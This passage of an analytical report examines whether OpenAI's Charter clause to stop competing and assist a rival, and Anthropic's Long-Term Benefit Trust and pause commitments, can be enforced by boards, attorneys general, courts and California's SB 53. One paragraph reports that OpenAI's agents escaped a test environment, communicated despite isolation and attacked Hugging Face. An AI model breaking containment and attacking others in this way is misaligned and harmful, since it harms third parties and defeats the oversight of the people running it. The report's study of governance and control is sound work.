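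This arrangement did not last long. The companies apparently ended it on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who traced its wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The panel would have had an easier job than a judge of the stop-and-assist clause, because it would have examined OpenAI's own system with OpenAI's cooperation, while the judge would have to forecast a secretive competitor's progress. Still, the episode suggests that OpenAI could have named a judge for the clause, and that the main thing missing was somebody in a position to insist on one. Microsoft had a contract and billions of dollars at stake. A careful rival has no contract with OpenAI until the two sign one of the Charter's "case-by-case agreements", and OpenAI can reject any terms the rival proposes.

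### The board's power in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board was once much better able to enforce the clause. From 2019 it controlled the commercial company outright. Investors could not vote for directors, who chose their own successors. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up to its open letter, the company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" ahead of any obligation to make a profit. If the board had believed a careful rival was close to AGI, it could have ordered the company to stop competing, and investors would have struggled to argue that their returns should come first.

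On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not invoke the stop-and-assist clause, but the next five days are the best available evidence of what the board could do when staff and investors opposed it.

The dismissal was legally effective, and Altman lost his job at once. But much of the company's value lay in people who could leave. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the directors. The board approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI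 with Anthropic, and he declined. Altman returned within the week, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

A law firm that later reviewed these events for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman, although his conduct had not required it. Even so, the board could not make the dismissal last.

An order to stop competing might have met the same resistance, since it would have threatened the value of everyone's shares, not just one man's job. It also might not have stopped the work, because Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and the researchers could probably have continued it there.

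This episode is only limited evidence about the clause. The directors explained themselves poorly and seem to have had no plan for keeping the staff. A board acting on a published promise could point to a text that employees had been free to read before they joined, and could prepare them for the decision beforehand. But OpenAI is now worth many times what it was in 2023, so its staff and investors would lose much more if it stopped.

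### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and make the nonprofit a minority stockholder that would run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education. After public criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, though it still wanted a more conventional company beneath the nonprofit. In a letter to California that month, OpenAI (2025) said that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies". It cited ChatGPT's more than 500 million users as evidence that it was spreading the benefits of AI widely.

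A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and supervises charities. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California, so both states had a say. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general can sue OpenAI on their behalf.

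The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier structure and with OpenAI's first proposal.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
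| Nonprofit's control | Over the company's management | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

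The clause survived, but with less legal force. The old operating agreement had put the Charter's principles ahead of profit across the whole business. The new company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, contains the mission but not the clause. Not For Private Gain welcomed the Charter's survival but concluded that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in that certificate.

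The two states also describe OpenAI's obligation differently. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". On a narrow reading, OpenAI complies as long as it keeps the Charter online, but a court might treat the description as a promise to follow the principles. Delaware's summary supports the broader reading because it lists "using the principles" in the Charter among the company's commitments. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI to have recommitted to the Charter's stop-competing clause.

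But OpenAI may be free to edit the Charter. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to some major changes, including a change to the company's mission, a change of control, or a weakening of the Foundation's special shares. Rewriting the Charter is not one of them. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", and a Charter rewrite may or may not count as one. The memorandum also identifies the Charter only by its web address and does not require the wording to stay as it was in October 2025.

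OpenAI can't end the agreement without the California attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute between the two. This makes OpenAI's obligation to publish the Charter harder to escape than a promise in an ordinary company policy. Anthropic's board, for example, could drop the promise to pause by amending its own policy.

### Would standing aside count as a safety decision?

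The company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests only when they decide questions of safety and security. They could therefore consider the financial loss from ceasing to compete, unless that decision were itself a question of safety and security.

OpenAI placed the clause under the heading "Long-term safety" and justified it by the danger of a race without "adequate safety precautions". That is a good argument for treating the clause as a safety matter. But giving up competing would also involve strategy, contracts and the future of the business, and OpenAI has not said publicly how far "safety and security" extends.

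Even directors who ignored money might refuse to stop competing. They could sincerely believe that humanity would do better with OpenAI at the frontier, and the Charter supports them because it also commits OpenAI to staying there. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, does little to settle the question, and its wording has become less specific over time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form.

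### The Foundation's power over the company

If the company's directors refused to honour the clause, the OpenAI Foundation could use its power over appointments to replace them with people who would. Other stockholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation held 26% of the votes and cast them all against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to be in favour for it to pass.

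The obstacle is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would in effect be overruling themselves. The two who sit only on the Foundation's board are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. The Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director with no seat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If both wanted OpenAI to stand aside, they would still need the votes of four of the other nine directors for a majority.

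OpenAI must give directors who serve on both boards annual training on their separate duties. The training may help conscientious directors keep the roles apart, but they would still be judging their own earlier decisions. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

Much of the Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. At the end of 2025 its holding was worth about $167 billion, making the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times. About $140 billion of that was in shares it already owned. If ceasing to compete halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose some $70 billion on those shares alone, money it could otherwise spend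 on curing diseases or protecting society from AI.

The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion would value the company at around $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the prospect of more shares gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. A charity may properly care about its endowment, but this financial interest makes the Foundation a less detached enforcer than its legal powers suggest.

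A stock market listing could add to the pressure. OpenAI ruled one out for 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, as Curry (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a later listing.

### Can the safety committee order a stop?

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI's models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California also required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter, the committee's chair, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive.

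The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has emerged since then. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not pushed back. No details are public, so it isn't clear how long these delays lasted or how much they cost. OpenAI also decided in September to shelve a model on safety grounds, which shows that it can hold back a product, but that is a much smaller step than ceasing to compete.

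The committee's known powers match the clause poorly. The memorandum specifically mentions halting releases, but not halting training or helping a competitor. OpenAI could obey an order not to release a model while continuing to build a better one. The committee may have wider powers under its contract or under a board resolution from September 2024, but OpenAI has published neither.

An incident in July 2026 showed why a veto over releases may come too late. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Blocking a release would not have prevented the attack,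 because it began during internal testing.

Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. It found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, though the company must provide whatever resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Part-time directors without staff could probably review a safety report before a launch, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a rival lab was within two years of AGI. Kolter's committee has no announced role in making that judgment.

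Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described their roles differently when he testified at the same trial. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff doing safety research, so he may not have meant to deny its role in oversight. But if he thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants, he is unlikely to lead it in forcing the company to stop competing.

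### Two sets of principles

The five principles that Altman published on 26 April 2026 omit the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. They mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). The Charter was full of phrases such as "we will" and "we commit". A news report on index.vn described the new document as more about AI's place in society, including who should make decisions about AI and how much infrastructure the world needs.

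OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still online with the clause intact when Not For Private Gain checked in early September 2026. OpenAI still states there that the Charter "will guide us" throughout the development of AGI. But in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones.

The new principles may add to the Charter, with the clause still standing. OpenAI has not announced that it revoked the clause, and a short statement of values need not repeat every earlier promise. The company may also no longer take the clause seriously and leave the page up because California requires it to. OpenAI has shown little publicly of how it regards the clause, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

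Anthropic explained its reasons when it withdrew its promise to pause, so critics could argue with them. OpenAI has given critics no comparable decision to dispute. It can act as if its promise did not exist without the embarrassment of breaking or revoking it, at least until someone with authority asks for an answer.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its original purpose in court. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-making business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. His claims did not rest on the stop-and-assist clause, but a ruling on the founding mission could have shown how much weight courts give to OpenAI's early promises.

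After three weeks of testimony in California, the jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. It found that he had sued after the three-year limit had passed, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the final decision. She accepted the verdict, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

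The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which does not establish that his accusation was false. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the verdict when he said, according to the Daily Journal, that the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts" and that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". The verdict also does not show that OpenAI abandoned its mission and escaped on a technicality, because no court has decided whether it abandoned its mission.

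The case does show how hard it would be to sue over the clause. If a similar three-year limit applied, a claimant would need to know when OpenAI had broken its promise, and the trigger is so vague that the date would be almost impossible to determine. A claimant who sued as soon as a rival seemed close to AGI might be unable to prove that it was, but one who waited for proof might miss the deadline, as Musk did. By then, the rival might also have built AGI, and a court could no longer order anything useful.

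A claimant also needs a legal right to sue. Musk could cite his donations, but most people have never donated to OpenAI. Musk also had a conflict of interest in defending the public interest, because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI argued that his attempts to hire away its staff should count against him, though the jury did not need to consider this.

### What the attorneys general could do

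The attorneys general have a clearer right to act than Musk had, and they don't profit if OpenAI falls behind. They would have the simplest case if OpenAI took the Charter down, since that would breach a written agreement. They could also sue if the company's directors put stockholders' money ahead of the mission in a safety decision, or if the Foundation's directors neglected their duties by allowing it.

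A lawsuit over a refusal to stop competing would be much harder to win. The attorney general would have to prove that the clause applied, and the directors could answer that they had considered it in good faith and concluded that no rival qualified. Courts are usually reluctant to replace directors' judgement with their own. A judge who did rule against OpenAI would still have to decide what to order. Ordering a company to "start assisting" a competitor is harder than ordering it to leave a page online, because it would mean settling which staff, computers and secrets to hand over, and whether the competitor even wanted them.

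Regular contact may therefore be more useful to the attorneys general than the threat of a lawsuit. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The office could use these meetings to ask whether OpenAI thinks any rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, what assisting one would involve, and who at OpenAI is watching for the trigger. The office is already investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

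Not For Private Gain and OpenAI disagree about enforcement and also about whether competing always serves OpenAI's mission. OpenAI says it serves its mission by competing, because it needs customers, money and the best models to spread AI's benefits widely. Not For Private Gain argues that the clause separates building AGI from making sure AGI goes well, and that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. OpenAI has never had to choose between these views in public.

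The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. In September 2026, before the first report had appeared, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in it that the company was still committed to the clause, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. Written confirmation would make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that the new principles had replaced the promise. If OpenAI wrote that it was no longer committed, the attorneys general would have a reason to ask what they had obtained by insisting on keeping the Charter.

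## Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust make Anthropic stop?

The LTBT is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the OpenAI Foundation, since Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. It chooses most of Anthropic's directors but, unlike the Foundation, has no financial stake in the company's success. The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop training or releasing a model, but they can choose directors who would. Their power therefore depends on how quickly they could choose those directors and who could overrule the trustees.

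### How the trust works

The LTBT is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows in which trustees pursue a stated aim. Most trusts instead hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their interests. The LTBT's aim is the same as Anthropic's public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The trust holds one share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, this share generally lets the trustees elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. It gives them no vote on other stockholder matters and no right to profits.

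Anthropic designed this arrangement to change whom its directors have to please. To stay on an ordinary board, a director has to satisfy the stockholders, who usually want a higher share price. Four of Anthropic's seven directors have to satisfy the trustees, who gain nothing if the price rises. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have suitable incentives "at key junctures" where its decisions would affect people far beyond the company, which would surely include a decision about whether to pause.

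The trust has seats for five trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Investors therefore can't replace a trustee they dislike, but it is also hard for anyone outside the trust to replace trustees who have become passive.

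Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the company's mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trustees have few powers besides choosing directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must warn them before taking certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The S-1 expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

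### A majority that lasted 38 days

Under the plan Anthropic announced in September 2023, the trustees could choose one of the company's five directors at first and three by 2027. The delay gave Anthropic time to learn whether the arrangement worked before the trustees could control the board.

The trustees appointed directors slowly. They chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official, followed in February 2026. By then the board had grown to seven seats, and a new charter that month entitled the trustees to fill four. On 14 April they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. This gave directors chosen by the trustees a majority for the first time, more than two and a half years after Anthropic announced the trust.

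Kreps resigned on 22 May, which left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by stockholders. The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the company's charter. Under that charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees had therefore gone at least four and a half months without using their legal right to a majority of the board.

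In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, the trustees had not yet chosen a majority of the directors. They did not publicly object, perhaps because they agreed with the change. The later vacancy overlapped with preparations for the stock market listing. In September, Anthropic asked stockholders to approve a new structure that would give its founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

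Finding good directors takes time, and candidates must have no serious conflicts of interest with a company that sells to almost every industry. But a body that takes months to fill one vacancy in normal times might struggle to replace several directors during a dispute.

### Who the trustees are

Four people were serving as trustees in late October 2026, and the fifth position was vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes their backgrounds:

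- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. He joined the trust in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. He joined in October 2026.

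Only Shah remains from the first five trustees. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The membership can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but by late October he was no longer a trustee.

The trustees are experienced and would probably be hard to intimidate. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs is used to judging technical evidence. But none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

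A good governance body can tell whether management followed its procedures, disclosed conflicts of interest and answered the directors' questions. Judging whether a promise to pause applies would be harder, because it may require deciding whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. METR's specialists could not reach a firm answer to that question after eleven weeks inside the company. The trustees can hire or consult experts, but they would still have to decide which experts to believe, and the people they were thinking of overruling would have the best access to the evidence.

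### Who holds the other votes

Anthropic's public offering closed on 20 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
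| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Stockholders decide most matters by the general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trustees don't choose. The founders hold their majority of that vote through a single Class F share, which the Founder LLC owns. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark are members of the LLC. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute the share.

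A majority of the founders directs how the Class F share votes, so four people can decide the outcome. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split evenly over who should be a director. A candidate who gets 60% of the Class A votes then gets 60% of the Class F votes too, so the ordinary stockholders have in effect chosen the director.

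A founder can lose membership in the Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters report. The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the founders can keep control even if they give away almost all their ordinary shares.

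Lichtenberg estimates that each co-founder still holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave about $4 billion. If a pause halved the share price, each would lose about $2 billion of personal wealth and $8 billion intended for charity. The pledge reduces the personal temptation to keep going, though founders may also be reluctant to lose money they plan to give away.

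Large business partners have no ordinary votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, before slight dilution from some extra shares. All of their stock was Class N. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but they only join the pool that holds 49.9%. Zinner notes that suppliers also have contractual rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw the financing they have promised. A supplier could use those rights without having any votes, although nothing shows that any has done so to press Anthropic about safety.

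The listing also removed the one director whom investors had clearly chosen. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that start-up investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. A general vote, which the founders control, now fills that seat and those of Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trustees' share of the board stayed at four of seven seats.

This structure strongly protects a pause that the founders want. Investors could not vote the founders off the board, and the prospectus had warned buyers that Anthropic might act against their financial interests, even in the long term. A pause that the founders oppose is much less protected, because the four directors chosen by the trustees would have to outvote the three elected mainly by the founders.

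The trustees may not fully control even their four seats. According to Zinner, filling one of the four requires additional approval, so the trustees can choose only three of the seven directors on their own, one short of a majority.

### Who can take the trustees' power away

The LTBT's designers wanted the trust to be changeable. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by the law professor John Morley and two other lawyers, describes three ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

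The article calls this last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The trustees choose their own successors, so without it nobody could correct a group that had become incompetent or had misunderstood its purpose. The designers also regarded the trust as a "modest experiment". They made the required majority grow over time because they expected Anthropic to gain experience with the trust and its technology to become more powerful.

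According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from November 2024 changing the trust without the trustees' consent required approval from holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock and 85% of stockholders' voting power. Stockholders with a little over 15% of the total votes could therefore block a change, as could founders with a little over a quarter of the founders' voting stock. An investor could not have dismantled the trust over the founders' objections, and the founders would have needed broad support from other stockholders to do so.

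That rule does not seem to have been in the company's charter, since loops found nothing in the October version that let stockholders override the LTBT. The charter did allow the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only if the trustees and large majorities of several other classes consented. So loops inferred that the power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

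Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that, after the listing, the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees join them. That makes the Class E stock important, because it lets employees vote on certain protections in Anthropic's structure, though it carries no economic rights and no say in ordinary business.

Under the old rule, a change needed 85% of the voting power, and so the support of people with many different interests. On Mowshowitz's reading, a change now depends mainly on two groups who both work at Anthropic. They know much more about the technology than outside investors do, and many of them joined because they worried about AI. But a pause would interrupt their work and might devalue the shares they hold or expect to receive.

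Employees might protect the trust, however. If the founders need employees' support to overrule the trustees, trustees who want a pause only have to persuade enough employees to withhold it. That would be easier if employees had seen the same evidence of danger, as those who receive the unredacted Risk Reports might have. Stokel-Walker also thought the structure would be very hard to change, because several parties would have to agree.

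### If the trustees want a pause and the founders don't

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that the trustees believe has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and they see clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Under Appendix A of the RSP, Anthropic would have to delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. But Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and approve a Risk Report that says so.

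The trustees would normally receive the report after that decision. They could ask for an outside review, which might give them the technical support they lack. But METR took almost twelve weeks to review part of the August report, and Anthropic could continue its work during a review.

The trustees can veto reports that rely heavily on the danger from other companies' models, but that veto would not help them here, because the executives are relying on their own judgement that the model is below the threshold. The trustees could still give advice, and a trustee who felt ignored could resign and say why.

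The trustees would next go to the directors they had chosen. The board can order management to delay a model and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. But directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgement, so the trustees can't dictate their votes. The vote would also be close, assuming the three directors elected by the general vote side with management.

| Directors chosen by the trustees | Vote on a pause | Result |
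|---|---|---|
| All four in favour | 4–3 | Anthropic pauses |
| Three in favour, one seat empty | 3–3 | Chief executive breaks the tie, if the October rule still applies |
| Three in favour, one against | 3–4 | Anthropic continues |

A single reluctant director or empty seat could therefore prevent a pause. The October charter barred a chief executive with a conflict of interest from breaking a tie, but it isn't obvious that owning shares would count as a conflict, since every proposal affects the share price.

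If a director chosen by the trustees refused to support a pause, the trustees could remove that director and elect someone else. Removal should be quick because the LTBT is the only holder of Class T stock. Finding a successor would take longer, because the trustees would need someone qualified, free of conflicts, and willing to join the board during a fight with the founders of one of the world's most valuable companies. They would also need an additional approval if they were filling the one seat that requires it.

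If the trustees already had successors lined up, they might do all this in two or three weeks. If they first waited twelve weeks for a review, and then spent as long searching as Kreps's seat had already been empty in October, they would need more than seven months. By their own assessment, AI would have been progressing twice as fast as before throughout that time, so Anthropic would have made more than a year's progress at the old pace before anyone told it to stop. The trustees could avoid much of this delay by keeping a list of people who had agreed to serve at short notice.

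Once the board had voted to pause, the founders would have no formal way to overturn the decision, at least for the moment. Their 50.1% of the general vote would not let them remove the directors chosen by the trustees. The board could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but he would remain a director as long as the founders kept electing him.

One way the founders could fight back would be to try to persuade the employees to join them in overruling the trust. If this required changing Anthropic's charter, Delaware law would normally require the board to propose the change before stockholders voted, and a board that had just ordered a pause might refuse. If stockholders could change the trust agreement directly, as the 2023 failsafe seems to have allowed, the board might not be able to stop them.

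The founders could also threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Anthropic's board would find it just as hard to run the company without its people, but the founders would have more to lose than OpenAI's employees did. A founder who quits can lose membership of the Founder LLC. If five of the seven left and stayed away for 90 days, the Class F share would lapse and the founders would lose control of the general vote. Ordinary employees who left would have no such control to lose, though they could lose any shares they had not yet earned.

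Trustees who expected this reaction might never start the dispute. Their power would still have some value, because management might also compromise to avoid a public fight, for example by delaying a model for a month while an outside reviewer examined it. The trustees could probably win a short delay more easily than a long pause, since few employees would dismantle the company's structure to avoid a month's delay. A long pause would give the founders and employees the motive and the time to organise.

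### Was the trust ever powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on an online forum, argued that outsiders knew too little to give Anthropic credit for the trust. The company had disclosed that a large majority of stockholders could change the trustees' powers, but not what size that majority had to be. If it was small enough, a few big investors could abolish the trust once it became inconvenient, and the trustees would know this before they tried to act.

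The critique also discussed who could enforce the trust. According to Morley and his co-authors, the trust agreement gave this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. The critic did not know what this meant in practice, but it could make the trustees less willing to support a pause. If they chose directors who ordered an expensive pause, stockholders might sue them for neglecting investors' interests. If they failed to act when a model was dangerous, the people at risk would have no obvious right to complain, and stockholders would have less reason to do so.

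Morley and his co-authors had a reasonable answer to part of this. Investors were being asked to put billions of dollars into a company whose board would eventually answer to people with no financial stake in it, and they might not have accepted the trust without some protection against reckless trustees. A trust that stockholders can change only with difficulty still constrains a company more than an ordinary policy, which the board can change at one meeting.

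The filings and later reports have settled some of the dispute. Amazon's and Google's stock carries no ordinary votes, so the fear that they might vote the trust out of existence now looks misplaced. The trustees do have the right to elect most of the board, and they have used it. But the critics were right that the trustees could be overruled, most likely by Anthropic's founders and employees, who were less of a concern in the early critique than outside investors.

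Other questions were still open shortly before the listing. In October, loops pointed out that the LTBT appeared to be party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict whom it could appoint. The trustees' choice has at least one limit, since one seat needs additional approval. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The board could claim that decision under its general authority over the company, but only if it knew there was a decision to make.

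The trustees' position may strengthen over time, because the Class T share has no expiry date, whereas the Class F share lapses if too many founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic once that happens. Management would then no longer have a guaranteed majority of the general vote, but ordinary stockholders would elect the remaining directors, and they have more reason to resist a costly pause. For now, the founders have the votes to defend a pause they believe in, and the trustees would have trouble imposing one on them.

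## What can courts and regulators enforce?

If Anthropic's founders and trustees disagreed about a pause, neither side could be sure of winning inside the company. Courts and regulators could in principle intervene, but most of the law that now applies to frontier labs requires a lab to follow its current published safety policy and lets it replace that policy with a weaker one. The main exceptions are in European law and in claims based on the danger itself, which do not depend on what the lab promised.

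### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, when it applies safeguards and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds or require anyone to stop at them, so a framework with no pause clause can be lawful.

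If a framework contains a pause clause, SB 53 makes following it a legal duty. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and would have to show what the framework required and that the company didn't do it. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. In the earlier example, where stopping would cost a lab $40 billion, the Attorney General would have to prove 40,000 violations at the maximum penalty to match that cost.

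SB 53 requires a lab that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the law sets no standard for it beyond a general ban on misleading statements. The 30 days also seem to run from the date of the change, so a lab might adopt weaker rules, release a model under them and only then publish them. The Attorney General could argue that the published framework binds the lab until a new one replaces it, but the law is unclear on this point. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

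SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons immediately, meeting the law's 30-day limit. SB 53 may not cover the RSP, however. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new law, and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. California could argue that the RSP is also a framework under SB 53, because the legal definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If only the compliance document counts, the state can't fine Anthropic for breaking promises that appear only in the RSP, such as Appendix A's promises to delay.

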